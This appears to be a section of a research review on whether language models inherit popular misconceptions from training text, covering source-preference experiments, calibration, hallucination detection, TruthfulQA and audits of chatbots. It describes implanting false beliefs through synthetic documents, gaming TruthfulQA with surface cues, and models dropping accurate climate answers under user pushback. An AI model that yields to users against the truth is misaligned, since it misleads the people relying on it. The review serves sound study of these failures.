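Krestnikov originally explained his results in terms of compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits, because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. The correct way to solve a type of problem is a short rule that covers every example, while random errors have to be stored one by one. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so compression would not lead a model to favour either. If this were the full explanation, models should favour the truth more strongly when the false system is more complicated.

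Two experiments seemed to confirm this. In the first, Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with several and chose between them at random. With two false rules instead of one, the model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the false one in 79% of pairs, up from 47%. But the correct solution's share of the total probability hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model was dividing the same amount of probability between two wrong answers, so each received less.

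In the second, a false rule added a number from a table to the result of a multiplication, and he made the rule more complicated by enlarging the table. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew when compared with the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell to 51.3% when compared with all the answers the rule could have produced. He withdrew the claim that models filter out errors more strongly the longer the errors take to describe. Compression remains the motivation for the paper, but he no longer presents it as a mechanism he has measured.

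Whether a model can predict the error appears to matter more. In a further test, the false answer used one of ten fixed numbers, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem, which is a pattern a model could learn. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share fell to 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were unpredictable. Between the correct solution and the particular wrong one in the corpus, the correct one still had 65% of the probability, so the model may just have become less sure of the arithmetic rather than come to prefer the false answer.

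The main finding has an exception. When the table contained only one number, the rule was completely consistent, yet the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it is unclear which consistent errors escape filtering.

An error may be easier to filter when other text conflicts with it. Krestnikov also built a corpus in which some tasks depended on checking the results of the false rule. In the smallest models, the correct solution then won 71% of pairs instead of 47%. He measured this only by comparing pairs, a method that had misled him before, so it is only weak evidence.

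### From mathematics to folk beliefs

Mathematics is probably a favourable setting for the truth, because a model can learn the correct method from thousands of other problems and use it to predict the right solution to a new one. No such method shows that knuckle cracking is harmless, so the model has to learn the correction as a separate fact, just as it would learn the myth. The small advantage that truth had over random errors may therefore not exist for such facts. But medical text about what does cause osteoarthritis might help the correction, much as the checking tasks seemed to help the correct solutions.

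Krestnikov also tested ordinary text. He made a second version of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an equal mix of both versions, models gave the original version of a new paragraph the higher probability in only 46–49% of cases. They again showed no preference for the truth, although he couldn't properly control for paragraph length. He makes no claims about commercial models.

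Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, provide further evidence from outside mathematics. They trained eight models on false documents and then asked them directly about the claims. At a dose of 1,000, the models chose the false answer 95.8–100% of the time. The comparison models were trained on matching truthful documents, so the study shows what happens when false text replaces true text, not how a model settles a disagreement between them.

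The effect on the models' decisions was much smaller. In a game that relied on the same facts, the false documents raised the proportion of choices based on the false answer by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points. But when Tian and Rizoiu trained the models on truthful corrections, the models recovered the facts but not the decisions that depended on them. A model that has learned to say that cracking knuckles doesn't cause arthritis might therefore still advise a pianist with sore hands to stop cracking them.

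They also studied false posts about arson during bushfires. Models trained on the posts stated that people had been arrested for arson, even when they didn't repeat the inflated number of arrests. Misleading wording about arrests was enough to produce the claim. Models may likewise retain the general impression left by a popular error while losing its details.

Whether a model favours true or merely plausible answers can also change during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that separates the two. The prompt contained obviously true or obviously false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that goes by how a claim sounds will do badly. As pretraining continued, models switched back and forth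 between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, so more training didn't steadily improve their ability to tell truths from misconceptions. The knuckle claim sounds true, which could give it an advantage regardless of how often it appears.

### Newspapers against social media

In a real corpus, a forum post and a newspaper article may not have equal influence. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this with biographies of 1,000 invented people. They gave each person two conflicting sets of facts, covering date and place of birth, university, degree subject and employer. They wrote five differently worded biographies for each set, using a different style for each set, such as newspaper for one and social media for the other. Then they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all the biographies and checked which version of each fact it gave the higher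 probability.

The newspaper version won in 60.7% of pairs. Newspapers beat novels in 63.9%, scientific reports beat social media in 59.1%, and well-spelled text beat badly spelled text in 59.5%. Newspapers and scientific reports were about equal. Newspapers still beat novels when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the result wasn't due to the test sentences resembling newspaper prose.

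The preference varied widely in strength. The newspaper version won 77.6% of the time for dates of birth but only 52.5% for employers, close to chance. In Pythia, another open model of about the same size, newspapers beat social media in 77.3% of pairs. Two Chinese models tested in Chinese gave 57.2% and 60.1%. The preference was stronger in larger Pythia models.

Both versions appeared equally often, so the experiment measures the effect of style but not how many forum posts it takes to outweigh one newspaper article. The social media version still won about 39% of the time, so formality helps a correction somewhat but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

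### Learning which sources agree with the rest

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour formal text because it tends to agree with other text. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and began each biography with a newspaper's name. For some people, they added neutral biographies that supported one group's version more often than the other's. They then looked at other people about whom the two groups disagreed, but who had no supporting text.

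The model had no preference when the two groups had received equal support. When one group had received more, the model also preferred that group's version of the new facts, and the preference grew with the imbalance. It also learned a less obvious pattern in which all the texts came from one publication and those with volume numbers below 1,000 agreed with the majority.

The same method could undo a preference the model already had. Llama 2 normally favoured newspapers over novels, but this preference disappeared after the model was trained on extra text that supported both equally. When nine out of ten supporting texts agreed with the novels, the model favoured the novels.

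These experiments used invented people and further training of existing models. The researchers did not change a pretraining corpus to see whether the original preference for newspapers would still appear, so agreement with other text is a plausible but unproven explanation of that preference.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect with a different design. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless codes and trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. Definitions stated which person a code stood for, and questions with answers gave facts about that person. Every definition began with one of two random tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

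In a second round of training, the model saw only new definitions, and nothing in this round showed whether they were correct. When it later answered questions about the new codes, it still used the definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable tag. Ordinary next-token training had changed how much it learned from each source.

The difference was small, and it first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters. The researchers also couldn't explain why, when asked directly whom a code stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. The model may have learned to discount the bad source more than to favour the good one. The effect also weakened when the model processed more examples before each adjustment of its parameters, so it is uncertain how strong it would be in the training of a large commercial model.

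Labelling text by source can also affect which facts a model retains. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models retained less useful knowledge when seven eighths of their training text was junk, but that marking the useful text with a special token, similar to a website's name, could prevent much of this loss. The junk consisted of random facts that didn't contradict the useful ones, so the experiment shows that models can learn which sites are worth remembering, but doesn't test whether they can learn which are truthful.

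### When the error reaches a reliable source

Corrections of the knuckle claim often come from doctors and newspapers, so a preference for formal text should help them. If the claim and its correction were about equally common, this preference could be enough to make the model favour the correction.

The same preference would make a model more likely to learn an error that gets into newspapers or scientific papers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested something close to this by making the tags slightly unreliable. When 95% of the definitions with the good tag were true and 95% of those with the bad tag were false, the model learned false definitions with the good tag better than true definitions with the bad one. A model can therefore pick up the occasional mistakes of a source that is nearly always right. The researchers warn that common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way,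 because so much other text appears to support them.

The beta amyloid claim that Greenberg traced is a worrying kind of error because scientific papers endorsed it far more often than they disputed it. Neither writing style nor agreement with the majority would have helped a model find the contrary evidence. Nobody has tested whether models repeat this claim.

If a model learns which sources are reliable from how well they agree with other text, a popular error makes the sources that repeat it seem more reliable and the source that corrects it seem less reliable. The effect is probably small for any one error, because a medical website that contradicts a myth about knuckles agrees with other text on thousands of other points. It would be more serious in a subject where most of what people write is wrong, such as a fashionable diet.

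Repetition may also overcome a preference for good sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models prompts with conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. Most of the models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media users. But when the prompt showed the same social media user's information twice, all of them switched to it. When the prompt named two social media users as sources but showed their information only once, the models mostly kept to the government's version, so the switch depended on repeating the information rather than adding a source.

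This resembles the behaviour of the naive observers in Eyster and Rabin's model, who treat every copy as new evidence. But Schuster and colleagues studied text in a prompt, and a model may handle repetition differently when it learns from text during training. Researchers could test this with Li and colleagues' biographies by training a model on one newspaper article and a growing number of social media posts that contradict it. The number of posts needed to change the model's answer would show how much weight it gives a formal source relative to informal ones.

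## Are inherited errors stated with confidence?

A model trained to predict text should give a popular error a high probability if nearly all the text on the subject repeats it. It is harder to establish that the model then states the error confidently, because most tests of confidence use ordinary quiz questions rather than known misconceptions, and few control the training data.

### Matching the text and matching the truth

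When a well-calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

A language model's probabilities can be calibrated to its training text or to the truth. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) call a model calibrated if the claims it generates with a certain probability appear about that often in natural writing. If 70% of passages about knuckle cracking say it causes arthritis, a model that says so 70% of the time is calibrated in this sense. To be calibrated to the truth, it would have to be right on about 70% of the questions where it is 70% sure.

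Base models often do well by the second standard too. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics. Base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly always well calibrated.

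Their explanation is that training removes easily corrected mistakes. If the answers to which a model assigned 70% probability were right only 60% of the time, lowering their probability would reduce the cross-entropy loss. But this works only if the training text contains the right answers. Where the text mostly repeats an error, lowering the error's probability would increase the loss, so training should keep the model confident in the error.

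A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about popular errors. Suppose it is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. If 50 of the questions concern popular errors and the model gets all of those wrong, it is right on about 95% of the rest. The overall score doesn't show that the model was 90% sure of 50 answers that were all wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that calibration always depends on which questions the tester chooses.

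The training that turns a base model into an assistant often makes it overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimization. OpenAI had also found that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions worsened after reinforcement learning. An assistant could therefore be more confident in an inherited error than its base model was, unless the later training also corrected the error.

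### A hundred posts that agree

Suppose that 100 forum posts in a row say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Each writer saw the earlier posts and had private evidence that points to the truth 60% of the time. A reader who knows the posts form an information cascade should be about 69% sure of the claim. A reader who counts every post as independent evidence would put the odds in its favor at about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

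A model that learns by predicting the next token is trained on the posts, but not on how they depend on one another. In a cascade, the next post will repeat the claim whatever private evidence its writer has. The best forecast therefore gives a probability of nearly 100% that the next post will repeat the claim, even though the best estimate of the probability that the claim is true is 69%. The forecast is accurate about the forum, but anyone who takes it as the chance that the claim is true will be badly misled.

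This argument is about what training rewards and isn't based on measurements of any model. Training doesn't make a model count evidence as the naive reader does, and real text contains clues about copying. If 100 people judged independently with 60% accuracy, about 40 should disagree with the rest, so complete agreement suggests copying. Quotations, links and shared wording are further clues. A model could learn to use these clues if they helped it predict other text, but no known study has tested whether any model discounts a claim because it appears to have been copied.

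### Guesses and learned errors

Much of the theory of false answers concerns a different fault, in which a model invents an answer because it has seen too little. Kalai and Vempala proved that, for arbitrary facts such as what someone had for lunch,

rate of invention ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms.

The earlier prediction about birthdays builds on this result. A calibrated model must assign some probability to claims that don't appear in its training data. Far more of these claims are false than true, and the model can't distinguish between them, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

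Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models trained on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of invention rose from about 0 to 50%. In further experiments, which included fine-tuned language models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced invention by up to 40%. All the repeated examples were true, so the experiments don't show what repeating a falsehood would do. But the method doesn't depend on the examples being true, so it could also make a model surer of a falsehood.

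The theorem doesn't cover popular errors, but it suggests why they should look different from guesses. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent answers about things that appear repeatedly in its training data, as popular errors do. The model can learn such an error as thoroughly as a true fact, so its answer may not show the uncertainty of a guess.

Kalai and colleagues also list errors in the training text as a cause of false answers, but they don't analyse this cause mathematically. Their main addition is that most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. Only one of the ten popular tests they examined could give any credit for admitting uncertainty.

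They propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 60% sure of a birthday would lose three points on average by answering, so it does better to abstain. But a model that is 98% sure of the arthritis claim would gain 0.8 points on average, so it would answer. The rule discourages guesses, but it can't make the model less sure of an error it has learned well.

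### What uncertainty checks miss

Researchers can often detect a guess by asking the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy,

−Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers with each meaning. Ten different answers give an entropy of about 2.3, and ten answers that mean the same give zero. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

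If a model outputs "arthritis" ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, just as it is when a model outputs "Paris" ten times for the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors and write that it is "not suited" to consistent errors learned from the training data, such as common misconceptions.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detection methods catch errors that a model repeats consistently, using four open models. An error counted as self-consistent if the model's preferred answer and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. A method's score is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples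 and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The method that looks for variation between answers fails on self-consistent errors partly because the researchers selected errors that didn't vary. Other methods also did worse on these errors, which is more telling. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.67–0.85 on varying errors and 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent ones. Detectors trained on the model's internal activity did better, but they lost accuracy too. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

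Self-consistent errors are not necessarily popular ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training text may cause them but didn't test this, and one of their findings counts against it. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters made a self-consistent error on a question, a Llama model with 70 billion consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. If both had learned these errors from the same popular web pages, we would expect more overlap. The comparison isn't decisive, because the Llama model is much larger and may have learned more of the corrections.

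The most direct evidence that shared errors produce confidence comes from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*. They trained models on questions about invented entities and mixed in wrong answers that were either concentrated on a few alternatives or scattered. They counted an error as confident if the model's confidence in it exceeded its average confidence in its right answers. As the share of wrong data grew, confident errors increased faster when the wrong answers were concentrated. This matches the difference between correlated and independent errors in the voting theory, and extends it from the model's choice of answer to its confidence.

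Confident errors also appeared when the training data contained no wrong answers. On average, each of these errors matched the correct answer to 27 similar training questions. Removing closely similar questions from the training data reduced confident errors from 0.7% of all answers to 0.1%. A confident error therefore doesn't prove that someone had written the same error before.

### What models report about their own confidence

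Users seldom see a model's probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. The answers are a poor guide to whether the model is guessing. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of open models gave *higher* confidence for fabricated answers than for correct ones. They scored 0.28–0.36 on the measure explained above, well below chance. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a milder problem, in which confidence was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones but was often still high.

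Some models report high confidence whatever they are asked. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on a consumer device. Its average reported confidence was about 99 out of 100, and 68% of its answers to factual questions were both wrong and confident. It also answered confidently when a question rested on a false premise. A model like this would presumably state a popular error with confidence, just as it would a random guess.

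These results weaken the contrast between guesses and learned errors. It holds best for how much a model's answers vary, and much less well for the model's stated certainty.

Few tests cover misconceptions themselves. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) tests an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary trivia and on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions that includes the one about knuckles. With a few examples in the prompt, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.05 on trivia and 0.39 on TruthfulQA. The larger gap probably reflects too little confidence rather than overconfidence in popular errors. The measure doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, but another score implies that the graders marked nearly all the TruthfulQA answers correct.

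### Do learned falsehoods survive a challenge?

Confidence can also mean sticking to a claim under pressure. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by teaching models false claims. For each claim, they had an AI model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim is true. They then further trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

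The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were about recent events, and others were technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most extreme contradicted basic knowledge. One example was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The models used the claims in other tasks as well as repeating them. One that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F could use the wrong temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. The models also stuck to most of the claims when challenged directly. When the researchers told a model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense, its agreement with the claim fell only slightly. When they asked it to find the errors in a passage based on the claim, it usually missed them. In a four-turn debate,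 a second model pointed out contradictions, and the trained model often argued back with details from the false documents.

Longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, also had a negligible effect in a Qwen model built for reasoning. The model switched answers partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

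The researchers also put a false claim in the model's instructions instead of its training data. The model used the claim at first but often abandoned it when challenged, so training on documents had evidently done more than make the model act as if the claim were true.

Claims that contradicted basic world knowledge were brittle. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. How likely the original model had considered a false claim was a fairly good predictor of how well the training would work. Slocum and colleagues didn't test the knuckle claim, but it resembles the durable kind because it sounds reasonable and conflicts with no basic law.

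The experiment differs from how a model would pick up a web myth. The new documents all agreed with one another, so any contrary evidence had to come from the model's earlier training. They totaled about 20 million tokens on a single claim, and the model was trained on them after pretraining. Models typically came to agree with a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, with more absurd claims requiring more. These numbers can't be applied to a pretraining corpus, where a myth is spread thinly among trillions of tokens and competes with its correction.

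Slocum and colleagues also tested whether labelling documents as false would stop a model from believing them. They began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of which parts were untrue. The notices weakened belief only in the most absurd claims and had little or no effect on the plausible ones. The model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked, but it still learned their content.

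One kind of warning did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose instructions said that the claim was false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer presented the claim as true. Putting the same instructions at the top of ordinary documents was less effective.

This is a reason to doubt that putting the label "myth" above a vivid account of knuckle damage would be enough to stop a model from learning the false claim. But apart from the notice at the top, the documents in the experiment supported the false claim throughout. A good debunking explains why the claim is wrong and gives the right answer, so a model that ignored the heading could still learn the correction from the rest.

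## Do current models still repeat popular misconceptions?

Leading models now correct most false claims when asked about them directly. They are much less reliable when a claim comes up during another task, when the user insists on it, or when it appears in search results. TruthfulQA, the test that includes the question about knuckles, provides the longest record of progress on direct questions, but flaws in the test make it hard to tell how much models have improved.

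### GPT-3 and the 817 questions

Lin and colleagues' test has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and finance. They tested the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 using what they had learned, but didn't test them on the model first. The set was therefore deliberately hard for GPT-3, so the score doesn't measure how often the model repeated misconceptions in ordinary use.

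Any answer that asserted nothing false counted as truthful, including "No comment". With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The corresponding human scores, 94% and 87%, came from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes per question.

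Larger models were less truthful. In one family of open models similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Small models may therefore have avoided falsehoods partly by giving uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose from a list of answers and could not be vague.

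The odd wording of the questions could also have caused the models' errors. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did *better* on these control questions. Rewording the original questions hardly affected the scores. Both results fit the idea that GPT-3 had learned the misconceptions from its training text. However, neither check involved counting the claims in that text, so the evidence for the fourth link of the chain, in which a model prefers a popular error to its correction, is indirect.

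### Why later models score higher

The trend with size has since reversed. In 2025 Lin and colleagues released a version of the test with one true and one false answer to each question. They reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Judging by the Cover* reports that recent models come close to the human score on this version.

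Further training of the base model probably explains part of the gain. In 2021, Lin and colleagues expected that making GPT-3 five times larger would do little by itself and that fine-tuning would help. In an early comparison, InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further with human feedback, was more truthful than the original at the same size, as they had predicted, but still scored well below humans. Newer models also learn from different corpora, so this comparison doesn't show how much of their improvement comes from further training.

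Those corpora may include the test itself. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, and other papers quote them. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), for example, quotes GPT-3's answer about knuckles. A model could learn the right answers to these questions without becoming better at resisting other misconceptions. It is unclear how much this has raised the scores of the leading commercial models, because their training text is private.

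Models can also exploit the way the answers are written. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. For example, if two options say the same thing in different words, neither is likely to be the one right answer. The two-answer version prevents this trick but leaves others. *Judging by the Cover* describes a classifier that looks only at six features of an answer:

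- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its length in words
- the average length of its words or word fragments
- how varied its vocabulary is.

The classifier picked out true answers 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negations helped most, and without it accuracy fell to 62.5%. The link between negation and truth is partly unavoidable, because the true answer to a question about a myth is often some form of "no, it doesn't".

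The classifier was trained on answers already marked true or false, so it shows how much a model could gain from these features but not how much any model actually gains. Similar cues were presumably present in 2021, when no model did significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed most of the cues by cutting the test from 790 pairs of answers to 476, the ranking of models stayed much the same. The cues may still raise every recent model's score by a similar amount.

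Published scores are hard to compare. In May 2026, the top model on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard was Granite 3.3, which has only 8 billion parameters and scored 66.9%. Presumably the developers of the strongest models don't submit results to it.

A newer set of questions gives better evidence that the improvement is real. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 300 false claims from 21 subject areas and put each one to eight models. When the claim stood alone, the models corrected it 80–99% of the time. They can't have trained on this test because it didn't exist yet, although some of its claims may well appear in older tests. Not all the claims are popular errors, so the result shows that these models can recognise many kinds of falsehood, including some that few people believe.

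### What is true and what sounds true

Whether a base model judges claims by truth or by plausibility can depend on when its training stopped. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tested saved copies of two open models, Olmo 3 and Apertus, from different points in pretraining and found that the models switch between the two. The switches can be abrupt. In a companion test, the prompt contained three arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60, so a model copying the pattern would answer 4 instead of 8. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 scored 81% on this kind of problem after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion.

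Scores on ordinary tests stayed steady over the same period, so the switches weren't just noise. A single extra training step changed almost nothing, which suggests each state is fairly stable while it lasts. The researchers think general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for limited space in the network, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which kind dominates. Larger models switched less on easy tasks but still switched on harder ones.

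Olmo 3 is unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract and relearned it within 40 billion tokens. By the same reasoning, a base model that endorses a misconception at one point in training may still contain the correction, so testing a single saved copy could mislead us about what the model has learned. The choice of copy still mattered after extra training in mathematics, when one copy scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions and a later one scored 29.8%. Repeating this comparison with misconceptions would be useful.

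A model's answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. Park and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues in which models answered questions like those in TruthfulQA less accurately when the user appeared less educated. These were older models, but the result is another sign that a model can contain both a myth and its correction, and that the context determines which one it states.

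### Claims that models leave uncorrected

People often mention false claims without asking whether they are true. For example, someone might ask for the text of a poster telling piano pupils that cracking their knuckles causes arthritis. Chen and colleagues tested this by placing each of their 300 false claims inside a routine request that described a task, specified the output and discouraged unrequested comments. Another language model judged whether each reply corrected the claim or went along with it.

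| Model | Corrected the claim when it stood alone | Corrected it within a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

Each model failed to correct between 19% and 90% of the false claims in a task that it had corrected when they were presented alone, so ignorance can't explain these failures. General ability isn't the main factor either, because the two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, did better than four of the frontier systems.

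The highest rates probably overstate how often this happens in practice. The requests told the models not to volunteer comments, so a model that didn't comment was following instructions. Each claim also appeared in up to ten different requests, and Chen and colleagues report a median of one to four attempts before a model went along. This suggests that one failure was enough for a claim to count as uncorrected. If so, the rate for any single request would be lower.

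Chen and colleagues looked for the cause inside Qwen3.5-9B. The model assigned similarly low probabilities to the words of the false claim in both settings, with a correlation of 0.96, so the task hadn't changed how it processed the claim. However, the model's internal activity in the two settings diverged in the middle layers. The researchers then calculated the average difference in activity between cases where the model corrected a claim and cases where it complied, and added this difference to the model's activity as it wrote. This raised its correction rate from 0% to 58.2% on the claims it had previously failed to correct.

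If a model leaves a user's false claim uncorrected, the error came from the user and was not inherited from the web. But the finished poster would still contain the claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and if someone put it online, that claim could end up in a later training corpus.

Models also back down when users argue with them. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes a study, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users disputed them. The first answers were right, so this has more to do with agreeableness than with errors in the training text. But it makes good results on tests like TruthfulQA less reassuring, because those tests ask each question only once. A person who firmly believes a myth is presumably more likely than others to dispute the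 correction.

### Errors from live search

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The system had apparently found a single joke comment, posted on Reddit eleven years earlier, and repeated it as advice. Hardly anyone believes that glue belongs on pizza, so this was not a popular error.

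The best-known recent audits of chatbots mostly test whether they repeat false claims in the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly runs such tests on leading chatbots. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims in January repeated falsehoods more than 28% of the time. An earlier audit found a rate of 35%, nearly double that of a year before, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard attributed that rise to live web search and to chatbots declining fewer questions, so that they answered even when the only information online was wrong.

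One of the claims was too new to have come from pretraining. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a claim spread that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on this claim six days after it first appeared online, and six of them repeated it as fact.

We can't infer from these percentages how often a chatbot would repeat an old myth about health, law or programming. NewsGuard chooses claims that are already spreading and that reliable sources may have had little time to correct, whereas doctors have been debunking the knuckle myth for years. How testers access the models also matters. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported errors by ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in 2026, OpenAI objected that the testers had used its programming interface instead of the ordinary product. Google said the testers had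 used outdated models.

A search tool often returns pages that contradict one another, and models don't always mention the disagreement. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into separate claims and compares each with every retrieved page. A claim is in conflict if at least one page supports it and at least one contradicts it. An answer that describes both views can avoid such conflicts, because a page that backs only part of a claim still counts as support.

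Three models received 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, along with pages that disagreed. About half the claims in their answers were in conflict: 51% for GPT-5.4-Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Asking for a balanced answer made little difference, and the most insistent request raised Qwen3's figure to 56%.

That measure works better for questions of opinion than for myths. Suppose a search returns nine medical pages that say knuckle cracking is harmless and one blog that says it causes arthritis. A flat denial of the myth would count as a claim in conflict, even though it is the better answer. An answer about a popular error needs to reflect which pages deserve trust, because simply reporting that they disagree could make the myth look more credible than it is.

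Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* supports the idea that the choice of pages matters most. The study, led by Matthew DeVerna, tested top models on giving fine-grained verdicts on claims, which is harder than calling them true or false. Relying on what they had learned in training, the models scored about 0.1–0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They still performed poorly with advanced reasoning and web search, and improved mainly when given high-quality evidence that people had selected.

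### Siding with experts

Language models may also weaken popular errors, if they bring expert opinion to people who would otherwise have heard only what most people believe. The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted in Matthews's *Pro-social media*, argues that "whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it." In his view, social media moved influence from experts towards the public, and language models move it back.

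Matthews compares chatbots with American television news between the 1950s and the 1990s, when three networks gave most of the country much the same account of events. Social media feeds differ from user to user, but a chatbot behaves roughly the same for everyone until someone gives it a lot of context. He expects this consistency to draw people's sense of reality closer together. His main example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an immigration agent shot a driver in Minneapolis, users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok said she hadn't, which many people reading the exchange did not want to hear. Matthews is less sure about users whose chatbots flatter them into delusions, though he suspects they are a minority.

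X users made about 1.67 million English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to check a claim between February and September 2025, according to *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026). On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites later figures from the same project, which count 1,555,275 requests. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

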